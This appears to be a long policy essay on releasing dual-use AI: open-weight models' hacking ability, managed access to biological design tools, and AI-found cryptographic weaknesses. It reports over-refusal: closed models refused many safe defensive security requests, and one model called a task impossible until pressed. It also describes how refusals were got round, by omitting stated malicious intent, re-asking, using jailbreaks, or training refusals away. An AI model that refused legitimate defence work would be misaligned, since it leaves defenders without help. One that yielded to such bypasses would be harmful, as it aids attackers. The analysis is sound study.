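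In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers added a publicly known jailbreak. But it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks that didn't state one. This suggests that GLM-5.2 reacted mainly to how a request was worded, and an attacker can easily leave out any mention of wanting to cause harm. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got round this by asking again. K3.1 Pro refused nothing in December.

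Anyone with the weights can train refusals away, so a model without refusals mostly saves attackers some work. People with no technical skill can also use such a model as it is.

### Moonshot's filtered training data

If refusals are easy to remove, a developer might do better to leave the dangerous knowledge out. Moonshot said that it had removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training before the open release, so that the model would not push the limits of what freely available models could do. It also published results from its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

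| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| K3 | 33.3% |

K3.1 Pro scored 48 percentage points higher than K3 and would have scored 57 points higher without the filtering, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement. All four scores fit a test of 21 tasks (19, 18, 17 and 7 solved). If the test was that small, the filtering lowered the score by two tasks, which could well be chance.

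Moonshot's aim was relative, and it succeeded by its own test because DeepSeek had already published a model that scored higher. This argument about marginal risk has the usual weakness that the baseline moves. K3.1 Pro can be far more dangerous than K3 and still add no risk beyond that of V4.1-Flash.

AISI's December result counts against the claim more directly. On the new ranges, K3.1 Pro reached a level that AISI had not seen in any open-weight model, so in attacks on whole networks it did push the limit that Moonshot said it wanted to respect. Attacking a network takes planning, persistence and skill with ordinary software as well as knowledge of exploits. Moonshot had trained K3.1 Pro intensively in coding and long tasks, and removing hacking material would not remove the abilities this training built. K3.1 Pro also started from K3, which could already sometimes complete the older company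 range.

The result does not show that Moonshot's description of its data is false. The model might have been even stronger without the filtering, but only Moonshot has the unfiltered version, so nobody else can check. AISI's ranges also did not separately test exploit writing, the skill in Moonshot's table. Moonshot's other claim, that K3.1 Pro remained behind the best closed models, has held up. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have both broken into Zero Energy, which K3.1 Pro failed to do in 12 attempts.

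Filtering might work better if a developer applied it from the start of training and tested the result on complete attacks. The evidence from biology is mixed, as the tests of gpt-oss showed. Filtering is probably harder in cybersecurity, because good programmers and system administrators need much of the same knowledge that an attacker does.

### Preparation time, and what defenders did with it

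AISI, like Anthropic, regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Organisations that received Mythos Preview in April had close to seven months. Those that had to wait for the public release of Fable 5 in June had less than five months, and lost about three weeks of that time to the US government's suspension order.

Two days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, open-source maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, according to published figures. Large companies seem to have done better with their own products. This doesn't show that people with K3.1 Pro can now find the remaining flaws, because AISI tested the model's ability to move through a network, not its ability to search source code.

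The closed models also gave many defenders little help. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) gave ten models requests based on 430 known flaws. The requests were for an explanation of a flaw, a demonstration that it was real, or a working exploit. The researchers classed requests as safe or risky based on security experts' judgments of how close each demonstration would bring someone to an attack. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but also 28–62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused, and completed 62–68% of the safe requests and 59–64% of the risky ones.

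The line between safe and risky is partly a matter of opinion, since any two experts agree on which side a demonstration falls only 82% of the time. But excessive refusals can do harm. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, during a test of their hacking ability. Saebo and colleagues write that closed models refused to help with critical parts of the defence, so Hugging Face switched to open-weight ones, including GLM-5.2.

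Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, concludes that systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. The patching figures support his point about speed. But the Hugging Face case is a fair objection to treating the lag purely as a head start for defenders, because when closed models refuse a defender's requests, the defender has to wait for an equivalent open model. Vetted access schemes are meant to solve this problem, but defenders need to join them before an attack.

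The results from the December ranges also suggest that thorough protection can still stop an attacker of this ability, but that basic protection does not do so reliably. AISI had protected the Doing Life network according to basic official guidance, with antivirus software on every machine and weak login methods disabled, and both models still got through in some of their attempts. Neither got through Zero Energy, where a security review had found no known route in.

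That may not be true for long. Faisal reports that the GPT-6 Astra models broke into Zero Energy in every run they completed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's frontier closed models during 2027. At AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months, open models would match a closed model released in early December between April and July. AISI said in July that it could not predict whether open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but K3.1 Pro repeated it on the ranges within months. Defenders also can't rely on timely warning, since AISI published its comparison with Mythos 5 about a month after Moonshot was due to release the weights.

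## Biological and chemical design tools: publishing with parts withheld

The models in the cyber tests are general-purpose, and most come from large companies. Many of the AI tools that design proteins, genomes and drug molecules come from universities, research institutes and small firms, which train them on biological or chemical data. These developers usually want to publish in scientific journals, most of which expect authors to share enough data and code for others to repeat the work. A developer who worries about misuse therefore has to agree with editors and reviewers on what to leave out.

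Since 2022, three groups have taken different approaches to publishing work that could be misused. Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that an ordinary drug-discovery model could produce toxic compounds, and withheld the specifics. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues showed that AI-redesigned proteins could get past the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders. They gave their sensitive data and code to a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which controls access to them. Evo 2 is a model trained on genomes. Its developers published the whole model but had left some viruses out of its training data.

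| | Urbina and colleagues, 2022 | Wittmann and colleagues, 2025 | Evo 2, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | the finding and overall results | the paper, overall results and less sensitive data | weights, code and training data |
| Held back | specifics of the method and compounds | redesigned sequences, screening result for each, code | nothing, but the training data omits some viruses |
| Who decides on requests | the company that owns the model | an expert committee working with IBBIS | nobody, since anyone can download it |
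| What an outsider can check | the argument, but not the count | most of the analysis, if the committee approves | nearly everything, including the effect of the omission |

### A drug-discovery model and 40,000 predictions

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company, uses AI to look for new medicines. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited it to talk about how such software could be misused. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes how Urbina and the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, tested their own model for such misuse. In under six hours, on a 2015 Mac, the model generated about 40,000 compounds that it predicted to be highly toxic. Some were known chemical weapons and many were new.

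Urbina, Ekins and colleagues published a short commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and briefed the White House science office. The journal's reviewers could see the details of their approach, but the commentary left them out, so other readers have to take the figure of 40,000 on trust.

The figure is also a count of predictions. The researchers made none of the compounds and did not examine whether anyone could. If 1% of the compounds were as toxic as predicted, there would be 400 of them, but the commentary gives no basis for estimating the actual share.

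Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that these programmes have repeatedly found that what is possible in theory may not work in practice. Easier design raises an attacker's chance of success, one of the terms in the expression for expected harm, only if design was part of what held attackers back. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons work.

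Testing the compounds would help settle this, but it would also mean making chemical weapons. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe thought the researchers were right to stop once they had shown that the threat was plausible. The commentary is therefore good evidence that someone with ordinary equipment can misdirect a drug-discovery model, but very weak evidence about how much closer that brings anyone to a weapon.

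The disagreement shaped views on how to respond. Urbina and colleagues suggested waiting lists for sensitive tools and a hotline for reporting misuse. They also wanted developers to offer models through a hosted service and share code and data on request, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considered regulation premature without proof that the technology could readily lead to weapons.

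### DNA screening and the IBBIS tiers

Someone who designs a protein on a computer usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a manufacturer, which checks the customer and compares the order with known toxins and pathogens. In late 2023, while preparing an example for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft used open-source design tools to produce thousands of altered versions of one toxin. The screening software at the companies they approached missed nearly all of them.

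They and their partners then widened the test to 72 proteins and roughly 70,000 variants. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that after its developers updated it, the software caught almost all of the variants that seemed likely to be dangerous. As with the toxic compounds, nobody made the proteins, so it is unknown how many would have worked.

The researchers kept the problem confidential until the fixes were in use, as people who find software flaws often do. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann says that the major screening systems had a fix within a week or two and that the first version of the paper took a month. Working out what to publish took most of the next two years. The fixes came much faster than those to open-source software under Project Glasswing, probably because few organisations write DNA screening software and the researchers had involved them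 in the work.

The officials and biosecurity specialists whom the team consulted disagreed about publishing the details. Some thought nobody could build defences without them, and others thought the team should never share them. The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz was not surprised, since the team wanted to prevent the wrong people from replicating it.

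The team solved this by dividing the sensitive material into three tiers: the redesigned sequences, the sequences with a record of which ones the software had flagged, and the code. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS says in the podcast that the team asked how much publishing each item would help someone who wanted to do harm. That person could already download the design tools, so publishing some items would hardly help them. This marginal-risk comparison led the team to publish more. The October 2025 *Science* paper contains a good deal of information that the December 2024 preprint had left out.

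According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, applicants give their name, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement, including a promise of confidentiality, before they receive anything. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. When US advisers proposed a similar arrangement for the bird flu papers in 2011, no institution existed to decide who qualified.

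Alexanian describes the rules as more a list of reasons to refuse people than a list of qualifications. Applicants without an institution can explain why they don't have one, and the committee gives its reasons to anyone it turns down, who can then reply. This is considerably more open than having an author answer emails as they arrive, though the committee that refused the applicant is apparently also the one that considers the reply.

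Even a small scheme takes work. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a report for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes an unnamed organisation with a nearly identical study and plan. The organisation expected to spend staff time on every applicant and to need lawyers for the data agreements and export rules. The report draws on six such cases, and several of the organisations had negotiated with publishers over what to release.

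### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 learned from DNA much as a language model learns from text. Its developers, led by the Arc Institute and the chip company Nvidia, released it in February 2025. They trained it on more than 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code from over 128,000 whole genomes and other samples, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains*. The journal version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2026), confirms that the parameters, the code for training and running the model, and the dataset are public.

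Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They then tested whether the exclusion had worked, and ScienceBlog reports that Evo 2 performed poorly on the excluded viruses, doing no better than chance on some tasks. Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* describes the exclusion more narrowly, as covering viruses that infect humans.

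The model can still be useful for viruses outside the exclusion. ScienceBlog also describes an experiment in which researchers made AI-designed viruses that attack bacteria. Sixteen of them worked, or about 5.6%, which implies that the researchers tried around 285 designs. The low rate suggests that most designs fail even in expert hands, so someone with a list of designs is still far from having working viruses.

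Anyone can repeat the developers' tests of Evo 2 and inspect the dataset for viruses they missed. Nobody could check a closed model this way without the developer's help. But excluding viruses from the dataset restricts vaccine researchers as much as people who want to do harm, whereas IBBIS can give a virologist what it refuses to someone else.

The exclusion is also easier to undo than the IBBIS restrictions, because anyone can train the model further and many viral genomes are in public databases. The developers tested only the released version of Evo 2, whereas OpenAI had also tested gpt-oss after retraining it.

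### How RAND rated the tools

In 2025 RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index of AI tools for biology, which the researcher Sana Zakaria presented in January 2026. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) treats these tools as a different kind of threat from chatbots because they may produce something that does not exist in nature, while chatbots mostly help people find and apply existing knowledge.

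The index rates each tool on its misuse-relevant capabilities, its maturity and its availability. Roughly speaking, capability and maturity affect an attacker's chance of success and the damage that follows, and availability affects how many people could try. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the main results for 57 state-of-the-art tools:

| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 |
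|---|---|---|
| Red, of high concern | 13 | 23% |
| Amber, needing individual follow-up | 15 | 26% |
| Lower | 29 | 51% |

Eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open source. Since nobody can withdraw those eight, managed access could at most reduce the risk from the other five and from future tools. Built-in safeguards are unlikely to make up for this, since only about 3% of the 375 biological AI tools in a wider survey had any.

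The ratings do not measure how likely misuse is. A Red tool could be very capable and still be of little use to someone without a laboratory, and tools with the same rating may differ considerably. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static and has begun work on an observatory to track the tools over time. If developers release a new version every few months, a rating from 2025 could soon be too high or too low.

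Outsiders also cannot check how RAND applied its method to a particular tool, because the index does not name the tools it assessed. Vishnoi had to work from the index's categories in a project on the US and British rules for such tools. RAND had a good reason to withhold the names, since a ranked list of dangerous tools would help people who want to misuse them. But a developer whose tool was rated Red cannot publicly dispute the rating, and a scientist choosing between tools cannot take the ratings into account.

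### Grading tools and data by sensitivity

Carter and Butchello use the index as a starting point for deciding who should have which tools. Their framework has four risk levels. Above the lowest level, the rules are looser for using a tool on somebody else's server than for downloading it, because the host can monitor its use.

| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use it on the host's server |
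|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | everyone | everyone |
| 2, low | identifiable, legitimate users | everyone |
| 3, medium | the same, if they have a reason to use it | identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | the same, if a specific project requires it | identifiable, legitimate users with a reason |

At level 2, a host might check an applicant's email address and institutional affiliation. At level 3 it might also hold a video call with the applicant or look at their publications, and at level 4 it would examine the project's funding or ask a colleague about the project. A tool belongs at a higher level if its developers trained it on new experimental data, if it produces designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many organisms.

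Carter and Butchello's example of a level-2 tool is a model trained on diverse genetic sequences that works across many forms of life but has no experimental validation. Evo 2 fits this description fairly well, except that its developers validated some of its output in experiments, which could put it higher. The missing viral data is a reason to put it lower. If Evo 2 belongs at level 2, its developers were more permissive than the framework, which would have let everybody use the model on a server but limited the weights to people who identified themselves.

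Commercial developers already do something similar. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of its protein model AlphaFold 3 on its servers but gives the weights only to academic and other noncommercial users. The company EvolutionaryScale published a small version of its protein model ESM3 and kept the larger one on its servers. These arrangements are weak evidence of what a university with no product to protect would do, because restricting access serves a company's commercial interests as well as security.

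Another approach is to grade each type of biological data by how much it would help a model learn dangerous capabilities. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) propose five such grades, called Biosecurity Data Levels, in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*. More than 100 researchers have endorsed the general aim. Axios reports in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that most biological data would remain open, and only a narrow band would get protection similar to that of health records.

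The reasoning is that code and computing are already easy to get, so good data is often what a developer lacks. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees called a biological model simply a condensed form of its training data. The Evo 2 developers' exclusion of viruses doesn't stop the next developer from training on the same public viral data. Data levels would in effect extend that exclusion to everyone by restricting the data itself.

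Withholding data works only if the data isn't public yet, so Jaime Yassif of NTI recommends focusing on the very large datasets that laboratories will produce in the coming years. Yassif also considers it unresolved how broad the restrictions would have to be, and in particular whether controlling data on human pathogens would be enough. If models can learn the same thing from related organisms, restricting only human pathogen data would not prevent them from learning it, but broader restrictions would affect the work of many more scientists.

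Restrictions may do the most harm in an emergency. In the blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a biologist praises the proposal but asks how it would have worked early in the pandemic, when laboratories everywhere needed data on a new virus immediately. If 1,000 laboratories applied for a dataset and reviewers could check 50 a day, the last laboratory would wait 20 days. Approving laboratories in advance would avoid most of that delay, as would a rule that lowers the level assigned to data about a virus that is already spreading.

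In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), RAND researcher Guerra supports both large public projects to produce data for curing diseases and tiered access to the most sensitive datasets. Most company data is already proprietary, so new restrictions would fall mainly on universities and research institutes, where the habit of sharing is strongest.

### Who can repeat restricted work?

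Scientists share data so that other people can find their mistakes. Readers of Wittmann and colleagues' paper can check its reasoning and overall figures, but anyone who suspects an error in the underlying data has to apply to IBBIS for access. An approved applicant can rerun the analysis, but the confidentiality agreement may limit how much evidence they can publish. Other readers might then have to trust the critic as well as the authors. METR was in a comparable position when it reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss under a nondisclosure agreement.

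Partial access allows more checking than secrecy does. The *Science* reviewers got more detail by insisting on it. Alexanian says that biologists who had read many vague warnings about AI found this paper more convincing because it contained data. Urbina and colleagues' reviewers also saw withheld details, but later readers have no standing procedure for doing the same.

Researchers can also test a claim without the restricted material. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues used harmless proteins to study in the laboratory what the original work had only predicted on a computer. Other groups could repeat such an experiment without handling anything dangerous. The experiment can't reveal a mistake in the original dataset, and it isn't fully independent because several of the researchers had also worked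 on the original study.

Rerunning the original analysis would also provide little evidence about whether screening works now. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA manufacturer that took part, notes in the podcast that the design tools in the study were already two years old. He would like someone to repeat the exercise about every six months. For these repeats, access to the code may matter more than access to the old sequences.

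The other complaint is about fairness. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at established, well-funded institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Applicants from a known laboratory can cite its publications and biosafety office, and its head may have met the reviewers. Some scientists may also avoid identifying themselves because they fear losing funding over their research interests. If these people stop applying, there will be fewer possible critics, and a larger share of them will already know the authors.

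But full openness is also unequal, because running a large model takes expertise and computers that a free download doesn't provide. A hosted service with a simple interface can reach more people than published weights, as Carter and Butchello argue, provided that someone pays for it. This works well for scientists who want to use a tool, but it is less helpful to those who want to examine how it works, because they need the parts that the host withholds.

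It is too early to say how the IBBIS scheme has treated applicants. Alexanian called it a pilot at its launch and hoped that a number of people would get through, but IBBIS does not appear to have published how many have applied or been approved. Informal sharing has a poor record. In 2023 Hamilton and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of how often authors share their data when researchers ask for it, and found success rates from 0% to 37%. Data also becomes harder to obtain as papers age, a problem that the endowment and the plan for a successor organisation should reduce.

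An approval rate alone would not resolve the argument about fairness. If 38 of 40 applicants succeeded, the committee might be generous, or people with weak connections might not have applied. IBBIS could publish figures on applicants' countries and institutions, waiting times and reasons for refusal, which would be much more informative and would reveal nothing about the proteins.

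## AI-found weaknesses in cryptography: publish or withhold

A mathematical method is much harder to restrict than a dataset, which IBBIS can send to one laboratory and refuse to another. The method may fit in a few pages, and anyone who understands it can explain it to others. In 2026 AI models began to find new ways to attack cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and shows who sent it. Anthropic published one such attack in July, with demonstration code. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use and would keep their methods secret.

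### Why an attack on cryptography is dual-use

Most secure connections begin with public-key cryptography, which relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and, as far as anyone knows, very hard in the other. In RSA, one of the oldest schemes still in wide use, a computer multiplies two large prime numbers almost instantly, but someone with only the product cannot feasibly work out the primes. Nobody has proved that the reverse calculation must be hard, but cryptographers believe it is because decades of attempts to find a fast method have failed. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that only a handful of problems are suitable for public-key cryptography, and that too few people have studied them for anyone to be sure that no better attacks exist.

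Looking for attacks is the main way to test a cryptographic scheme. If designers learn of an attack early, they can lengthen the keys or abandon the scheme. A criminal could use the same attack to read private messages, or to forge the digital signature that shows a software update came from its maker.

Maintainers can fix an ordinary software flaw with a patch, so researchers often keep such flaws secret until the patch is ready. A weakness in the mathematics of a cryptographic scheme affects every product that uses the scheme. Fixing it usually means replacing the scheme, which can take years because both ends of each connection have to support the new one.

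Finding an attack may take a lot of work, but once it is published, everyone else needs only the time to read about it. Running the attack can still take a lot of computing power, which limits the number of people who can use it (N in the expression for expected harm). Researchers completely broke SIKE, an earlier candidate for a US standard, in an hour on a laptop, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). An attack that occupied a data centre for a year would be available mainly to governments, at least until somebody improved it.

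### HAWK: publication before anyone used the scheme

In 2022 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US cryptography standards, asked for additional signature schemes that would withstand quantum computers. A quantum computer could break most signature schemes now in use if anyone built one powerful enough. HAWK, one of the schemes submitted, had reached the third round of the competition after two years of expert review.

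An Anthropic researcher then examined HAWK with Claude Mythos Preview. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave the model general guidance. Finding, developing and checking an attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage.

Cryptographers measure a scheme's strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. The attack roughly halves HAWK's strength. For the smallest version, a weakened one that the designers provided for researchers to practise on, it reduces the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. At 20 million steps a second, the old attack would take about 29,000 years and the new one less than four hours. The versions proposed for real use remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the lost strength but make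 HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June, consulted academics, and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. It published the full method on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

The argument for publishing the attack was strong because nobody was using HAWK, so there was nothing to attack. If Anthropic had withheld it, NIST might have made HAWK a standard, and the attack would have become more dangerous as people adopted HAWK.

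But publication did reveal something about AI capabilities. Green notes that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics and mostly applied known tools more thoroughly. Other groups with a capable model could therefore hope for similar results against other schemes. In its July article, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that immediately affected systems in use, and suggested that academia, government and industry work out an answer together. About four months later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in such systems, although they did not consider the threat immediate.

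### The warnings of December 2026

The announcements were confusing partly because they followed another Anthropic result. On 30 November the company published research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind NIST's main post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The research described a theoretical attack that lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in some lattices. Outside cryptographers and the US government had seen the work before publication, and independent experts did not consider the attack practical. The warnings that followed concerned different findings.

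| Date | Source | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December | National Security Agency (NSA) | AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use, and operators of US national security systems should "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography |
| 2 December | NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office | the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" |
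| 2 December | eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI | organisations should adopt post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible |
| 3 December | UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | the discovery was new and valid, and had nothing to do with the lattice research |
| 3 December | NIST | its post-quantum standards remained secure, and it would soon set earlier dates for retiring older ones |
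| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | their unreleased models had found the weaknesses |
| 8 December | Anthropic | Claude users could no longer develop attacks on widely used cryptography |

The two US government messages of 2 December are compatible. Replacing cryptography takes so long that even a weakness nobody can yet exploit widely may be a reason to start immediately. The NSA was also addressing operators of the most sensitive networks, who already had a 1 January deadline, as Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. But most readers saw an urgent warning and a reassurance on the same day, with no technical details to reconcile them.

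*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. Bitcoin, which relies on public-key cryptography, fell sharply, and cybersecurity shares rose. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that some experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to change algorithms quickly.

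The NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery concerned algorithms in use. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse would not name them or say whether an attack required a quantum computer. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness, and said that it would remain "the domain of national security". He did not explain why. The attack may require computing power or skill that only governments have, or he may have expected the method to stay secret.

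On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement. They had found the weaknesses separately "in recent months", reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies brought forward the migration of their systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. They also restricted access to the findings and withheld the methods and the exact dates of discovery.

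### Restrictions on the research itself

Three days later, Anthropic went further with a new usage policy that forbids using Claude to develop "novel or improved methods to break widely used cryptography". Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to break encryption*, reports that automated checks enforce the rule on Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The checks cover the current standard algorithms and their intended replacements. Users may still add encryption to an app or look for bugs in encryption software.

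The ban applies even to the security teams in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, whose vetting normally gives them more freedom to work on software flaws. Anthropic may have decided that it could not control a method once a customer had found it, however trustworthy the customer.

Anthropic expects the checks to affect fewer than 60 in every million Opus sessions (0.006%). Cryptographers are a tiny share of users, so this figure does not show how much the ban will interfere with their work. If 100 sessions in every million involved research on cryptography, the checks could affect more than half of them. Anthropic also warned that the checks might block permitted work, such as designing new encryption or studying number theory. It is unclear whether an outsider could still use Claude for something like the HAWK attack. The checks might not apply to a candidate scheme, because few people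 use it, but they also cover replacements for today's algorithms.

The NSA is considering wider restrictions. *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that specialists at AI companies might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and have to submit significant findings to the agency first. The NSA might also limit commercial users' ability to search for weaknesses. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) attributes the plans to two people familiar with the matter, so the details could change.

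According to Alspach, Google had already largely halted its cryptography research in November, and Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October. OpenAI reportedly stopped some of its work at the NSA's request. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the NSA shut down the companies' research, but Alspach's account does not support that claim for Google and Anthropic.

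### Do defenders need the details?

Defenders can act on the December warning without knowing the method, which is a good reason to withhold it, since an attacker who knows only that a weakness exists still has to find it. NIST already has replacement standards, which the companies say do not share the weaknesses. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything.

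Some data will remain exposed even if everyone migrates. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted information in the hope of decrypting it later. Suppose data must stay private for x years, an organisation needs y years to replace its cryptography, and an adversary obtains a usable attack after z years. Some of the data will be at risk if

**x + y > z.**

A hospital that keeps records private for 20 years and takes four years to migrate would need the attack to stay out of reach for 24 years. Delay still helps, because some recorded information loses its value every year. Signatures are less vulnerable to later attacks, since a forgery is useful only while somebody still accepts the old scheme.

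A company can name the affected algorithms without publishing the method, but Anthropic and OpenAI did neither. Soghoian, a specialist in privacy and security, argues that people without solid information panic and rush their upgrades. A hurried migration costs more than a planned one and can take important systems offline. NIST (2026) told organisations to start with high-risk and critical systems, but one with a thousand such systems may also need to know which use the weakest algorithm.

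Outsiders tried to infer the answer from the NSA's guidance, which told operators to remove some algorithms but temporarily accepted others. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure many websites and cryptocurrencies, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Because AI companies had disclosed the attack and the NSA mentioned no comparable advance in quantum computing, he also inferred that the attack worked on ordinary computers. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

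The list of algorithms to remove also has an innocent explanation. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that none of them is currently approved for US national security systems, and that the guidance does not describe any of them as broken. If Valsorda is right anyway, a capable attacker could have drawn the same conclusion, and withholding the names mainly hinders defenders. If he is wrong, some organisations will replace the wrong systems first. By 3 December, naming the algorithms would probably have helped defenders more than attackers, provided the names alone did not make the attack easy to find.

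People also disagree about who should decide. The NSA protects US government communications and breaks those of other countries, so it may benefit from knowing about a weakness before the public does. Soghoian asks whether it already knew about these weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. He wants NIST to speak for the government instead of the NSA, and cryptographers to receive briefings they are free to discuss.

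*AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry and independent experts who oppose the proposed restrictions also think limiting the research would harm US security. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This supports continuing the research more than it supports publishing it, and the companies want to do the research without publishing the methods. But spies could steal any unpublished attack, and Alspach reports that officials worry particularly about theft by China.

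### How long could the method stay secret?

Cryptographic secrets have sometimes lasted for many years. In 1974 designers at IBM knew of a powerful way to analyse ciphers and, after discussions with the NSA, kept it secret. Academic researchers published the technique around 1990, and one of the IBM designers confirmed the earlier discovery in 1994. Such secrets may not last as long now. In the 1970s few people outside governments studied ciphers, and they could not spend $100,000 running an AI model on the problem for a week.

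The December findings are evidence that a weakness now stays secret for less time, since Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses within months of each other. The evidence is incomplete because the companies did not say that they had found the same weakness and withheld the dates, so the discoveries might have come a few days or several months apart.

The dates are clearer for a result about 3-SAT, a logic problem. The task is to decide whether a list of conditions, each involving up to three yes-or-no variables, can all be satisfied at once. Many computer scientists had assumed that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that this assumption was wrong. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*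 (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found the core of its own solution ten days before OpenAI's release.

The simpler proofs show how quickly people can understand and improve a published method. They are weaker evidence about how long a secret lasts, because the researchers could start from OpenAI's proof. Anthropic's result is closer to the December case, since its model found the main idea before OpenAI published. However, Anthropic and OpenAI have some of the strongest models, and a group with weaker ones might need much longer.

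Announcing that a weakness exists also makes others more likely to look for it. When Anthropic first asked Claude to improve on known attacks against AES, a widely used cipher, Claude responded that the task was impossible, and it made progress only after a researcher pressed it to keep trying. People may give up on a well-studied scheme for the same reason, but they learned from the December announcements that at least one such search had succeeded.

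A simple calculation shows why the number of searchers matters. If k other groups each have a chance q of finding the method in any month, and their efforts are independent, then after t months

**chance that nobody else has found it = (1 − q)^(k × t).**

With a hypothetical q of 3%, the results are:

| Other groups searching | Still secret after 7 months (mid-2027) | Still secret after 49 months (end of 2030) |
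|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 22% |
| 5 | 34% | less than 0.1% |

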